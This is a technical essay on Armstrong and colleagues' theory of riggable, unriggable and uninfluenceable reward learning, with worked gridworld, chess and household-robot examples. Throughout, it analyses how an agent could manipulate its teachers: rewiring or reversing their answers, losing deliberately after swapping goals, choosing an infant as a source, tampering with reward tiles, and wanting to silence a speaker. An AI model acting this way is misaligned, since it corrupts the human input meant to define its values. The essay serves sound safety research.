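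All five conserve expected ethics if the agent starts by assigning a probability of one half to each of two utility functions. Not asking leaves both probabilities unchanged. An honest answer moves each to 1 or 0 with equal chances, and so does an answer from somebody the robot has rewired at random. Reversing people's answers swaps two equally likely results, so the average stays at one half. Armstrong called the last two options "not ideal".

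Reversal satisfies the condition only because the odds are even. If people would say "banker" nine times in ten, reversing their answers would cut the probability of banking from 0.9 to 0.1, which violates the condition. Random rewiring can satisfy it at any odds if the robot matches them, in this case by making people say "banker" with probability 0.9. An agent can therefore replace its teachers' answers with random ones that have the same probabilities.

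### What a meaningless coin flip is worth

Such a lottery can be worth paying for. In the gridworld version of the career example, Armstrong and colleagues let the agent collect either some money or a stethoscope, but not both. The banker function gives 10 for the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope. Neither gives anything for the other object. (The paper also charges a small cost for each turn.)

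If the agent is evenly split and can't learn any more, the money is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to it and the stethoscope 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It takes the money and expects 5. Now suppose that a fair coin will settle its reward function, with heads for banker and tails for doctor. On heads it takes the money and scores 10. On tails it takes the stethoscope and scores 1. Its expected reward is

$$0.5\times 10+0.5\times 1=5.5 .$$

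The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 points of reward for the flip. Without it, the agent takes the money, which earns nothing under the doctor function. The flip lets it switch to the stethoscope on tails, which earns it an extra point half the time.

The coin is unrelated to which career is right. If each career is equally likely to be right, an agent that follows the coin picks the wrong object half the time. Its average reward, judged by the right career, is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.75, compared with 5 if it had taken the money. Following the coin therefore loses 2.25 by the standard its designers care about, even though the agent counts it as a gain of 0.5.

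The same two calculations apply to Armstrong's list. The figures below leave out the cost of each action and assume that people give a definite answer however the agent asks.

| What the agent does | Probability of the banker function afterwards | Reward the agent expects | Reward by people's original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks, casually or emphatically | 1 or 0, equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
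| Rewires people at random | 1 or 0, equally likely | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Rewires people to give the opposite answer | 1 or 0, equally likely | 5.5 | 0 |

The agent has no preference among the last three rows, so it will choose whichever takes the least time or effort. Asking people would usually be easier than building a robot, unless they are hard to reach or slow to answer.

Under Proposition 6, an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, but it can still give up some reward to flip. Flipping would be a certain sacrifice only if the worst result of some other policy beat the best result of flipping under both reward functions. But going straight for the money gets 0 under the doctor function, while flipping and then taking the stethoscope gets 1 minus the reward given up to flip.

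### Why spreading the probabilities helps

The coin flip leaves the average probability at one half but spreads the possible results as widely as they can go. An agent can never lose by such a spread, apart from what it costs, if the spread doesn't change what its plans achieve. Let $p$ be the probability of the banker function, and let $v_B(\pi)$ and $v_D(\pi)$ be the rewards that a plan $\pi$ can expect under the banker and doctor functions. If the agent won't learn any more, the best it can expect is

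$$
M(p)=\max_{\pi}\big[p\,v_B(\pi)+(1-p)\,v_D(\pi)\big]. \tag{12}
$$

For any one plan, the expression in brackets is a straight line in $p$. The value of $M$ at each point is the height of the highest line there, so $M$ is convex, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards. In the career example, taking the money gives the line $10p$ and taking the stethoscope gives $1-p$. The lines cross at $p=1/11$, where the agent is indifferent between the two.

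Suppose an event moves the agent from $p$ to one of several new probabilities whose average is $p$. The agent can still follow the plan that was best at $p$, and because that plan's value is linear in the probability, it is still worth $M(p)$ on average. The agent does better on average if any of the new probabilities makes it prefer a different plan.

Settling the question completely raises the career agent's expected reward from the larger of $10p$ and $1-p$ to their sum, so the gain is the smaller of the two. The gain is 0.5 at even odds and peaks at about 0.91 when $p=1/11$, where the money and the stethoscope have equal expected reward. Armstrong treated this gain as an agent's incentive to learn, and added that it is also an incentive to randomise if learning is difficult.

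The gain depends on whether the agent changes its plan, and real evidence may not make it do so. Searching the mother's desk for a medical journal would leave the child's probability for banking at either 0.1 or 0.6. If the child is choosing between money and the stethoscope, money is still better in both cases, worth 1 against 0.9 in the first and 6 against 0.4 in the second. The search is therefore worth nothing to the child, even though it would reveal something about the mother's opinion, while the coin is worth 0.5 despite revealing nothing.

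*Learning and manipulating learning* warns that giving a process some of the properties people expect of learning doesn't make it learning. It compares this mistake to early symbolic AI, where naming a token "happiness" and linking it to a few other tokens didn't define happiness. The coin flip moves the agent's probabilities as evidence would, and its average is a martingale, but the agent learns nothing about what anyone wants.

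### Settling the question early

Armstrong illustrates a reason to randomise with a domestic robot. In an hour, a person will arrive and tell it either to tidy or to cook, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. It also has a switch that sets its reward function. If it sets the switch at random now, it can start specialising at once instead of waiting for the instruction.

Suppose the robot works for eight hours and scores one point for each hour spent on the right job. If it waits for the person's instructions, it can guess a job for the first hour and follow the instructions for the other seven, for an expected score of 0.5 + 7 = 7.5. If it randomises, its expected score is 8. But the switch matches the person's choice only half the time, so by the person's standard the robot averages only four useful hours.

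*Reward function learning* describes another robot that takes its values from the wrong source. The household now has an adult, who wants the robot either to cook or to wash, and an infant, who answers at random. The robot adopts the first answer it hears and never updates again. All four pairs of answers are equally likely, so asking either person leads to cooking half the time. The process is therefore unriggable, but the robot will ask whoever is nearer, even if that is the infant.

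The robot's earlier rewards and penalties show how much this matters. Cooking the pizzas is worth 1 under the cooking function, cleaning the mud is worth 0.5 under the washing function, and the robot loses 0.05 for every turn except the last. The infant is now one step to the west, where the washing lever used to be, and the adult is two steps to the east. If the robot can do only one job, its options are as follows.

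| | Turns that cost 0.05 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cook without asking anyone | 1 | 0.45 |
| Ask the adult, then do the job | 5 | 0.50 |
| Ask the infant, then do the job | 3 | 0.60 |

The robot asks the infant. Its average reward, measured by what the adult wants, is then only 0.225, less than half of what it would have earned by walking the extra distance.

This result depends on the robot being limited to one job. *Reward function learning: the value function*, the earlier post that introduced the lever-operated robot, assumes that specialised robots are more effective than generalists, but its grid doesn't enforce this. On the grid, an undecided robot can cook and then wash in three penalised turns, which also gives it an expected reward of 0.60. It then gains nothing by asking the infant and would lose 0.10 by asking the adult. An agent that can serve both reward functions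 at once has less reason to settle on one, whether by learning or by chance.

### Losing at chess on purpose

In the table for Armstrong's list, the agent had no reason to reverse people's answers instead of asking. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent does have a reason to make this kind of reversal. A coin decides which side the agent will play and what its goal will be. On heads it plays white and has the reward function $R_{\text{white}}$, which gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black and has $R_{\text{black}}=1-R_{\text{white}}$, so a draw counts in black's favour. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two goals without changing which side it will play.

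| Coin | Side the agent plays | Goal without the swap | Goal after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | White wins | White doesn't win |
| Tails | Black | White doesn't win | White wins |

Each goal has probability one half in both columns, so the process is unriggable. But swapping the goals makes the agent's task much easier, because it then has to play badly instead of well. Suppose the opponent is exactly as strong as the agent, and white wins a fraction $w$ of their games. The agent scores $w$ on average as white and $1-w$ as black, so without the swap its expected score is one half. If it swaps the goals, it can lose on purpose and expect a score of nearly 1, provided the opponent is still trying to win.

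The agent gains because the swap changes which goal goes with which side. The gain doesn't come from spreading the probabilities, since the coin settles the goal completely with or without the swap. The average of $R_{\text{white}}$ and $R_{\text{black}}$ gives every game one half, however it ends. This average stays the same after the swap, but it doesn't reflect how well each goal suits the side the agent has to play.

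Unriggability fixes the average of the reward functions the agent ends up with, but the agent can still arrange to get each function in the circumstances where that function is easy to satisfy.

A household robot could gain from reversal in the same way. Suppose its owner always asks for whichever job is harder that day, and cooking and washing are equally likely to be the harder one. Before learning which is harder, the robot could arrange to reverse the owner's request. It would still cook half the time and wash half the time, but it would always get the easier job.

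### "The moral value is the hard one"

The case that defeated Armstrong's first condition in 2015 also depends on such a pairing. The agent can make three of the easy good or one of the hard good, and it expects a reliable source to say that the hard good is the moral value. The 2020 paper doesn't classify this case, but we can derive the classification from equation 7. It depends on when the agent learns which good is easy. Let the function $u_c$ count cakes and $u_d$ count deaths.

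If the agent finds out before deciding whether to ask, asking and not asking lead to different averages from the same history, so the process is riggable. If it must decide before finding out and can't ask later, the two averages match and nothing it does afterwards affects which reward function it will have, so the process is unriggable.

| | Learns which good is easy, then decides | Decides, then learns which good is easy |
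|---|---|---|
| Average function if it asks | $u_d$ if cake is easy, $u_c$ if death is easy | $\tfrac12u_c+\tfrac12u_d$ |
| Average function if it doesn't ask | $\tfrac12u_c+\tfrac12u_d$ | $\tfrac12u_c+\tfrac12u_d$ |
| Result | Riggable | Unriggable |
| Expected utility if it asks | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility if it doesn't ask | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent refuses to ask in both columns, for the same gain of 0.5. Reordering the events changes the classification but not the agent's behaviour or its reason for it.

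This is consistent with the argument about spread. The answer will leave the agent certain of its values, and that certainty would help if the answer had nothing to do with which good was easy to make. The agent would then make three of the moral good half the time and one the other half, and expect 2, which is 0.5 more than it gets by not asking. But this answer always pairs the moral value with the good that is hard to make, which lowers the expectation by 1, to 1. If the source were going to say "the moral value is the easy one", the pairing would instead raise the expectation by 1, to 3.

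Timing makes the same difference in chess. If the agent could swap its goals after seeing the coin, it would be choosing between $R_{\text{white}}$ and $R_{\text{black}}$ from a known position, and the process would be riggable. In the household with the infant, a robot that somehow knew the adult wanted washing could get washing for certain by asking the adult, or an even chance of cooking by asking the infant. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that extra true information will generally make an unriggable process riggable if the agent can influence what it learns.

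Armstrong described an earlier form of the "hard one" case in a 2014 post, *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*. The agent gets one attempt at making a cake or a death. The easy task always succeeds, and the hard one succeeds with probability 0.1. Cake and death are equally likely to be moral and equally likely to be easy, which gives four possible worlds. An agent that knows nothing more picks a task at random, succeeds with probability 0.55, and values a success at 0.5, so its expected utility is 0.275. If it overhears that the true morality is the hard task, it can rule out two of the four worlds. Its probabilities for the two utility functions don't change, but its expected utility can now be at most 0.1, even with complete knowledge. Armstrong wrote that the agent would rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker, or simply not talked with them.

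A reader replied that this was only bad news. If someone thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, and a trusted friend then tells them it is worth 0.1, they have no reason to wish they had killed the friend. Armstrong answered that there is no conservation law for mixed statements about values and facts "unless we put it there by hand".

The reader is right about an agent that treats the four worlds as already settled. If it is certain that it will hear "the hard task", it must already give the other two worlds a probability of zero, so it can't expect more than 0.1 even if it covers its ears. Armstrong's agent can keep its 0.275 because its learning process counts the sentence only if the agent hears it. The agent would lose its reason to silence the speaker if its values depended only on facts that its actions couldn't change.

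## Learning that depends only on facts about the world

An agent with an unriggable process can still use its actions to influence which reward function it gets in which circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, uninfluenceability, under which the correct reward function depends only on the environment. The agent may not know which environment it is in, and it can look for evidence, but its actions cannot change which environment that is.

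An environment here fixes how the world would respond to every action, including actions the agent never takes. If the mother would say "banker" when asked, that is a fact about the environment even if the child asks its father instead. One reader of *Cake, or death!* had proposed a similar definition of worlds. But this definition isn't enough to prevent manipulation, since a process can still tie the reward function to whichever answer the child hears, so designers must tie it to the environment instead.

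### From environments to reward functions

To do this, designers write a rule, $\eta$ (eta), that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, $P(R\mid\eta,\mu)$. The agent can't observe its environment directly, so it averages over the environments that its history leaves possible:

$$
P(R\mid h_n,\eta,\xi)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi). \tag{13}
$$

A reward-learning process $\rho$ is uninfluenceable for the prior $\xi$ if there is a rule $\eta$ for which equation 13 gives the same probabilities as $\rho$ after every complete history.

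The last term is the agent's posterior, its probability for each environment after seeing the history. Bayes' rule gives

$$
P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)=\frac{P(h_n\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid\xi)}{P(h_n\mid\xi)},
$$

where $P(h_n\mid\mu)$ is the probability that $\mu$ would respond to these actions with these observations. How likely the agent was to choose the actions makes no difference, because that factor cancels. The agent therefore learns only from the world's responses.

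In the environment $\mu_{BD}$, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The names of the other three environments follow the same pattern. If the child is sure that its parents agree, its learning process is uninfluenceable. The rule $\eta$ assigns the banker function to $\mu_{BB}$ and the doctor function to $\mu_{DD}$, and the child can learn which of these two environments it is in from either parent's answer.

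Disagreement between the parents is not a problem if only the mother's opinion counts. The rule then assigns the banker function to $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, and the doctor function to $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$. Suppose that all four environments are equally likely and the father says "doctor". This leaves $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, so the child has learned its father's opinion but still gives each career a probability of one half.

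Armstrong and colleagues show the difference with two causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the general diagram, arrows lead from the policy and the environment to the history, and from the history to the reward function. The agent can therefore change its reward function by changing its policy. In the diagram for uninfluenceable learning, the environment and $\eta$ determine the reward function directly. The history still affects how much reward the agent gets and what it believes about its reward function, but no chain of arrows leads from the policy to the reward function itself.

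*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent of this kind, which it calls a direct learner. In its example, a user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change the rewards directly. An agent that maximises its observed reward uses the tiles to make both objects valuable, then collects both. A direct learner instead treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact. If it knows it can trust the user's correction, it visits the user as soon as possible and gathers diamonds. It would disregard a source it didn't trust.

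In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) translated between the two papers' diagrams and noted that, from the agent's perspective, the user's reward function is essentially part of the environment. But the terminology differs slightly. The 2019 paper calls a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to the definition of unriggability.

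### Why uninfluenceable learning can't be rigged

Suppose that an agent has seen the partial history $h_m$ and follows some policy $\pi$. Write $E_\pi$ for the average over the complete histories that may follow. The agent's expected final probability for a reward function $R$ is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_\pi\big[P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\big]
&=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,E_\pi\big[P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)\big]\\
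&=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi).
\end{aligned}\tag{14}
$$

The first line substitutes equation 13 and averages each term of the sum separately. The second line uses conservation of expected evidence, by which the agent's current probability that the environment is $\mu$ equals the average of its later probabilities. The result does not contain the policy, so every policy leads to the same expected probability for $R$. Multiplying by $R$ and summing over all reward functions shows that the average reward function is also the same for every policy, which is the condition in equation 7. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable.

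Equation 14 also conserves the probability of each individual reward function, which unriggability doesn't always do. This closes the gap in Proposition 6, whose proof works when these probabilities are conserved. An agent that maximises its expected reward under an uninfluenceable process will therefore never sacrifice reward with certainty.

The agent also won't give up reward for a meaningless coin flip. In the career example, an evenly split agent expected a reward of 5 from taking the money, and 5.5 if a coin flip first settled its reward function. Suppose instead that $\eta$ defines the correct career as the one people would originally have named. If the agent rewires someone at random, that person's answer gives no information about what they would have said before, so the agent's probabilities stay at one half and its expected reward stays at 5. An honest answer still raises the expected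 reward to 5.5.

If $\eta$ makes the hard good moral in every environment the agent considers possible, the agent that expects to hear "the moral value is the hard one" also no longer has a reason to avoid asking, as was the case under equation 3.

### Why equally likely answers don't suffice

If the child thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely and adopts the first answer it hears, its learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that this process is influenceable.

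Suppose that some rule $\eta$ did produce it. After the mother says "banker", $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely, and the child is certain of the banker function. Equation 13 then gives

$$
\tfrac12P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BB})+\tfrac12P(R_B\mid\eta,\mu_{BD})=1.
$$

Neither probability can be more than 1, so both must equal 1. In particular, $\eta$ must assign the banker function to $\mu_{BD}$ with probability 1. But after the father says "doctor", $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ are equally likely and the child is certain of the doctor function. By the same reasoning, $\eta$ must also assign the doctor function to $\mu_{BD}$ with probability 1, which is a contradiction.

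The argument needs only some chance that the parents disagree. Together with the earlier test for unriggability, this classifies every prior:

| Probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement | The child's process |
|---|---|
| Both zero | Uninfluenceable |
| Equal, but not zero | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Unequal | Riggable |

In a comment on Armstrong's comparison of the two formalisms, Ryan Carey guessed at a statistical analogy. He thought uninfluenceability was like a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and unriggability was like a treatment whose effects average out to zero. If the treatment is asking the father instead of the mother, it has these effects on the child's final probability for banking:

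| Environment | If the child asks its mother | If the child asks its father | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $\mu_{DB}$ | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch reverses the child's career in half of the four environments, but its average effect is zero when all four are equally likely. The analogy works if "effect" means an effect on the correct reward function rather than on the agent's beliefs about it. When only the mother's opinion counts, which parent the child asks still affects what it believes, because only the mother can tell it anything useful.

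### The link to the 2015 condition

Armstrong's equation 3 also rules out the child with four equally likely pairs. Neither paper includes this result, but we can derive it. The equation requires an agent's probability for a utility function, given any fact $h$, to stay the same on average whatever the agent does. Let $h$ be the fact that the environment is $\mu_{BD}$. If the child asks its mother, its probability for the banker function given $\mu_{BD}$ becomes 1. If it asks its father, this probability becomes 0. Equation 3 requires both values to equal the child's current probability given $\mu_{BD}$, which is impossible.

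The equation conserves the probability *given* $h$. Suppose that only the mother's opinion counts and that the environment is $\mu_{BB}$. The child's probability for banking *given* $\mu_{BB}$ is 1 whichever parent it asks, so equation 3 holds. Its overall probability for banking rises to 1 if it asks the mother but stays at one half if it asks the father. A condition that required these overall probabilities to be equal would forbid ordinary learning, since a good question should bring the child closer to the truth.

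The two conditions are equivalent when every environment is deterministic, meaning that it fixes each response with certainty. An environment $\mu$ and a sequence of actions then determine a single history, so equation 3 involves no averaging. Equation 3 therefore requires each reward function's probability given $\mu$ to be the same after every history that $\mu$ allows. Taking these probabilities as $\eta$ and averaging them over the agent's posterior gives equation 13. Conversely, for any rule $\eta$, the probabilities given $\mu$ do not depend on the history, so they satisfy equation 3.

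Restricting equation 3 to facts about the environment also rules out the earlier counterexample, in which $h$ was "the agent bakes a cake". An environment specifies what would happen if the agent baked a cake, but not whether the agent bakes one.

### Turning unriggable into uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart (their Theorem 4), even though some unriggable processes are influenceable. The counterpart may use a different set of environments and a different prior, but it matches the original process in two ways. After any history and action, each possible next observation has the same probability under both processes, and after every complete history, both give the same average reward function. Every policy therefore has the same value under both processes, so the best policies are the same.

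The construction starts with the agent's initial average reward function. For each deterministic environment, it then adds the change in this average that every possible action would bring about there, including the actions the agent won't take. For a process with a single action, this gives

$$
\eta'(\mu)=e_\rho(h_0,\xi)+\sum_a\big[e_\rho(a\,o_{\mu,a})-e_\rho(h_0,\xi)\big], \tag{15}
$$

where $h_0$ is the empty history and $o_{\mu,a}$ is the observation that follows $a$ in $\mu$. Longer processes repeat this at each step.

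The child with four equally likely pairs starts at $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent changes this by $\tfrac12(R_B-R_D)$, and hearing "doctor" changes it by the opposite amount. In $\mu_{BB}$, both parents would say "banker", so the construction adds the first change twice. In $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$, the two changes cancel.

| Environment | Reward function in the counterpart | Score for any history |
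|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ | 14.5 |
| $\mu_{BD}$ or $\mu_{DB}$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 5.5 |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and average to $R_B$, with a score of 10. If she says "doctor", the last two average to $R_D$, with a score of 1. In general, the average reward function of an unriggable process is a martingale, so the changes attached to actions the agent didn't take average to zero, and only the change for the action it took remains.

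These reward functions can be strange. In the gridworld, the banker function gives 10 for money and the doctor function gives 1 for a stethoscope. The function for $\mu_{BB}$ gives 15 for money and deducts half a point for a stethoscope, even though no parent said that medicine was bad. After hearing "banker", the original child is certain of the banker function, while its counterpart gives that function a probability of zero and matches it only on average. The construction also isn't unique. Armstrong and colleagues note that $2R_B$ for $\mu_{BB}$, $2R_D$ for $\mu_{DD}$ and zero for the other two would work equally well. In that version, a child whose parents disagree is indifferent to every outcome.

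### The ghost

In 2021, Armstrong described a more natural counterpart in which a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and answers with that opinion. There are now just two environments, one where the ghost favours banking and one where it favours medicine, and the reward functions are the original $R_B$ and $R_D$. The child still adopts the answer it hears, but that answer now reveals the ghost's opinion, which the child's choice of parent couldn't affect.

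To keep the probabilities of the observations unchanged, the ghost must favour banking with probability $p_{BB}+p_{BD}$, the chance that the mother would say "banker". The father's chance is $p_{BB}+p_{DB}$. One ghost can match both chances if and only if $p_{BD}=p_{DB}$. This equality holds in every unriggable version of the child's process, so the ghost works for all of them.

Ghosts also work far beyond this example, as long as no policy can change the expected probability of any individual reward function. Let a ghost secretly choose $R$ at the start, with the agent's initial probabilities. After each history $h$ and action $a$, let it produce the observation $o$ with probability

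$$
P(o\mid h a,R)=P(o\mid h a,\xi)\,\frac{P(R\mid h a o)}{P(R\mid h)}. \tag{16}
$$

These probabilities add up to 1 because the expected probability of $R$ after any action equals its current probability. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer the ghost's choice will then reach exactly the same probabilities as the original process, not just the same average.

A ghost can't reproduce a process that conserves only the average. One earlier robot became certain of $R_3=\tfrac12R_1+\tfrac12R_2$ if it went left, and learned either $R_1$ or $R_2$ if it went right. No reward function chosen at the start could fit both cases. Equation 15 gives this robot a counterpart that behaves in the same way, but only $R_1$ and $R_2$ can be correct, and going left leaves the counterpart undecided between them. The new model therefore excludes the possibility that the owner really wanted $R_3$.

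### Environments that can't exist

Armstrong and colleagues say that the theorem needs a large enough set of environments, which must sometimes include ones that the designers know are impossible.

In a variant of the career example, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses between them. The child sees both answers but adopts only the chosen parent's. This process is still unriggable if the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. But a child that sees "banker" from its mother and "doctor" from its father knows that it is in $\mu_{BD}$. Its reward function is $R_B$ if it chose its mother and $R_D$ if it chose its father, so even the strange functions in equation 15 can't fit the four original environments.

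The theorem solves this by adding twelve environments where the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. In one of them, choosing the mother produces the answers "banker" and "doctor", while choosing the father produces "banker" twice. If the prior gives all 16 environments equal probability, each pair of answers is still equally likely after either choice. A child that chooses its father and sees "banker" twice can no longer be sure what it would have seen if it had chosen its mother. Four environments are consistent with what it saw, and their reward functions average to $R_B$. A ghost that rewrote the papers after the choice could also produce this variant.

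The opposite problem arises when designers put too much randomness inside one environment. Suppose a robot looks at a fair coin and takes cooking as its job if the coin shows heads, or washing if it shows tails. If the designers describe this as a single environment that produces heads half the time, looking at the coin can't change the robot's posterior over environments. Equation 13 would then require the probability of each job to stay at one half, but looking at the coin settles which job the robot has. The process therefore counts as influenceable, although the robot has no control over the coin. The designers can fix this by describing two environments, one where the coin shows heads and one where it shows tails.

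Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proved that designers can rewrite any random environment, for a fixed number of steps, as a deterministic one with all the uncertainty in its starting state. The rewritten version preserves even what several agents would find if they shared the environment, took different actions and compared results.

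The ghost fails this stricter test. When the four pairs are equally likely, two children who question different parents hear different careers half the time. If a ghost controls both parents, the two children always hear the same career. A single child who asks one question can't tell these cases apart. In the same 2018 paper, environments are equivalent if one agent can't distinguish them, and counterfactually equivalent if several agents couldn't either. The parents and the ghost are therefore equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent.

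### The same behaviour with a different meaning

The swapped chess game shows that the theorem guarantees little about behaviour. In this game, the agent could swap its two possible goals before a coin toss decided which side it would play, and then lose on purpose. In an uninfluenceable counterpart, the goal is a fact about the world, fixed from the start, with each goal equally likely. The agent's action changes which side it will play.

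| Goal, fixed in advance | Side if the agent does nothing | Side if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| White wins | White | Black |
| White doesn't win | Black | White |

The agent sees each side half the time whether it acts or not, and each combination of action and side comes with the same goal as in the original game. Its best policy is therefore still to act and play badly, with an expected score of nearly 1.

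In the counterpart, that policy is reasonable, because someone who only wants white to win and can choose which side to play should take black and lose. In the original game, the same moves subvert the designers' intention that the agent try to win for its own side. The two games are equivalent under Theorem 4 because equivalence there depends only on the probabilities of observations, the average reward functions and the values that follow from them, not on what the reward functions were supposed to represent.

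*Learning and manipulating learning* calls unriggability a syntactic condition and uninfluenceability a semantic one. Designers can check unriggability with algebra, whereas uninfluenceability concerns what the agent is learning about. The chess example suggests that uninfluenceability means little unless the designers actually believe in the environments in their model. If they may add a ghost to the model whenever they need one, they can make any unriggable process count as uninfluenceable without making it safer.

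### What happens when the child finds a diary

An agent with more information could tell the parents and the ghost apart. Armstrong argued in 2021 that true information about the parents will generally make an unriggable but influenceable process riggable.

Suppose that the child starts with four equally likely pairs and then finds its mother's diary. This raises the probability that she will say "banker" to 0.8, while the father's stays at 0.5. If their answers are independent, the four pairs now have these probabilities:

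| | Father would say "banker" | Father would say "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mother would say "doctor" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two kinds of disagreement have different probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1, so the process is riggable. Asking the mother is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and asking the father is worth 5.5. The child will ask its mother, and would give up as much as 2.7 points to do so.

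The child also has a reason to seek out the diary. Suppose the diary is equally likely to show that the mother's probability of answering "banker" is 0.8 or 0.2. The information is true, but the child uses it only to choose which parent to obey, asking its mother in the first case and its father in the second. Reading the diary raises its expected reward from 5.5 to (8.2 + 5.5)/2 = 6.85, and its chance of becoming a banker from 0.5 to 0.65.

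A process that lets the child read such a diary was never formally unriggable, because equation 7 must hold after every partial history. The danger is that designers check a model without the diary and then deploy an agent that can find one. Some discoveries would do no harm. For example, a diary that raised both parents' probabilities to 0.8 would leave the two kinds of disagreement equally likely, at 0.16 each. But Armstrong thought such a balance would be a coincidence unless the two answers had a common cause.

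The ghost is a common cause of both parents' answers. If the child finds the ghost's diary and now expects "banker" with probability 0.8, it expects this from either parent. Asking either is worth 8.2, so the child still can't gain by choosing between them. By Equation 14, the same holds for every uninfluenceable process. New evidence changes the agent's probabilities for environments, and this can move the average, but $\eta$ stays the same and no policy can shift the average further.

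The mother's diary also breaks the equivalence in Theorem 4, which holds for every history in the original model but not for histories that designers add later. The counterpart process uses reward functions such as $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$. If its child is given the diary that points to "banker" and the father then says "doctor", $\mu_{BD}$ has probability 0.8 and $\mu_{DD}$ has probability 0.2, so their reward functions average to $0.3R_B+0.7R_D$. The original child would have adopted $R_D$ alone.

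In *Reward function learning: the value function*, Armstrong had called uninfluenceability the ideal and unriggability a weaker property with many of the same benefits. The diary example shows that designers can rely on those benefits only while they know what information the agent can get.

### Asking one of two guards

The same analysis applies to Armstrong's example of two guards, one truthful and one a liar. He counted it as proper learning to immediately ask a randomly chosen guard about cake and death and accept the answer, because the answer rules out two of the four combinations of guard and preference.

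However, the guards always disagree about this question, so if the red guard would say "cake", the blue guard would say "death". An AI that hears "cake" from red and one that hears "death" from blue have therefore ruled out the same combinations and learned the same fact about the world, yet they adopt opposite values. No rule $\eta$ can produce both results, so the process is influenceable if the AI's own action picks the guard. This is true even if the AI happens to decide by tossing a coin, because the definition covers every history, including those that follow from the other choice.

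Whether the AI can rig the process depends on its beliefs. Let $t$ be its probability that the red guard is truthful and $c$ its probability that humans prefer cake, and treat the two as independent. It expects red to say "cake" with probability

$$
tc+(1-t)(1-c),
$$

and blue with the remaining probability. If the AI has no idea which guard is truthful, $t$ is 0.5 and both probabilities are 0.5, so the process is unriggable. If $t$ and $c$ are both 0.9, they are 0.82 for red and 0.18 for blue. An AI that finds death easier to provide will then ask blue, who is probably the liar. Learning about the guards has the same effect as finding the mother's diary, which is why it matters that Armstrong's AI asks immediately.

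His claim does hold if something outside the AI's control picks the guard, such as a coin that somebody else has already tossed. The result of the toss is then part of the environment. Together with the guards' dispositions and people's preferences, it determines a single answer, which the AI can discover but not change, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Even so, it is a poor way to find out what people want. A fair coin picks the truthful guard half the time, so the AI ends up with people's actual preference only half the time, even if it was 90 per cent sure of that preference before it asked.

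## Ways to make a learning process unriggable, and their test in a gridworld

Most of the learning processes described so far depend on what the agent does, so no rule $\eta$ fits them. Armstrong and colleagues show how designers can build such a rule from any reward-learning process. The designers fix a default policy, and the agent tries to find out what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy.

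### The counterfactual method

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a note in an envelope. Suppose designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote on the note and put in the envelope an hour ago. If the agent obeys, its learning process is uninfluenceable, since it can't change what was on the note then. If they instead tell it to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself.

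The designers could instead ask for the function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. This process is again uninfluenceable, even though it also concerns the future. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what people would have written without the agent.

To turn this into a formula, take any environment $\mu$ and imagine running the default policy $\pi$ in it. Apply the original process $\rho$ to each complete history that could result, and average:

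$$
P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho). \tag{17}
$$

This equation does not include the agent's real actions. The designers fixed $\pi$ in advance, so the probability of $R$ depends only on the environment, and $\eta_\pi$ is the kind of rule that equation 13 requires. Using it there gives a new learning process, $\rho_\pi$, which is uninfluenceable for every prior and therefore also unriggable.

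If the default policy for the child choosing a career is "ask the mother", Equation 17 gives the rule described earlier, under which only the mother's opinion counts. A child who knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" is then certain of the banker function before asking anybody.

If the default policy is to toss a coin to pick a parent, the rule gives each career a probability of one half wherever the parents disagree. A child who discovered such a disagreement would stay undecided permanently.

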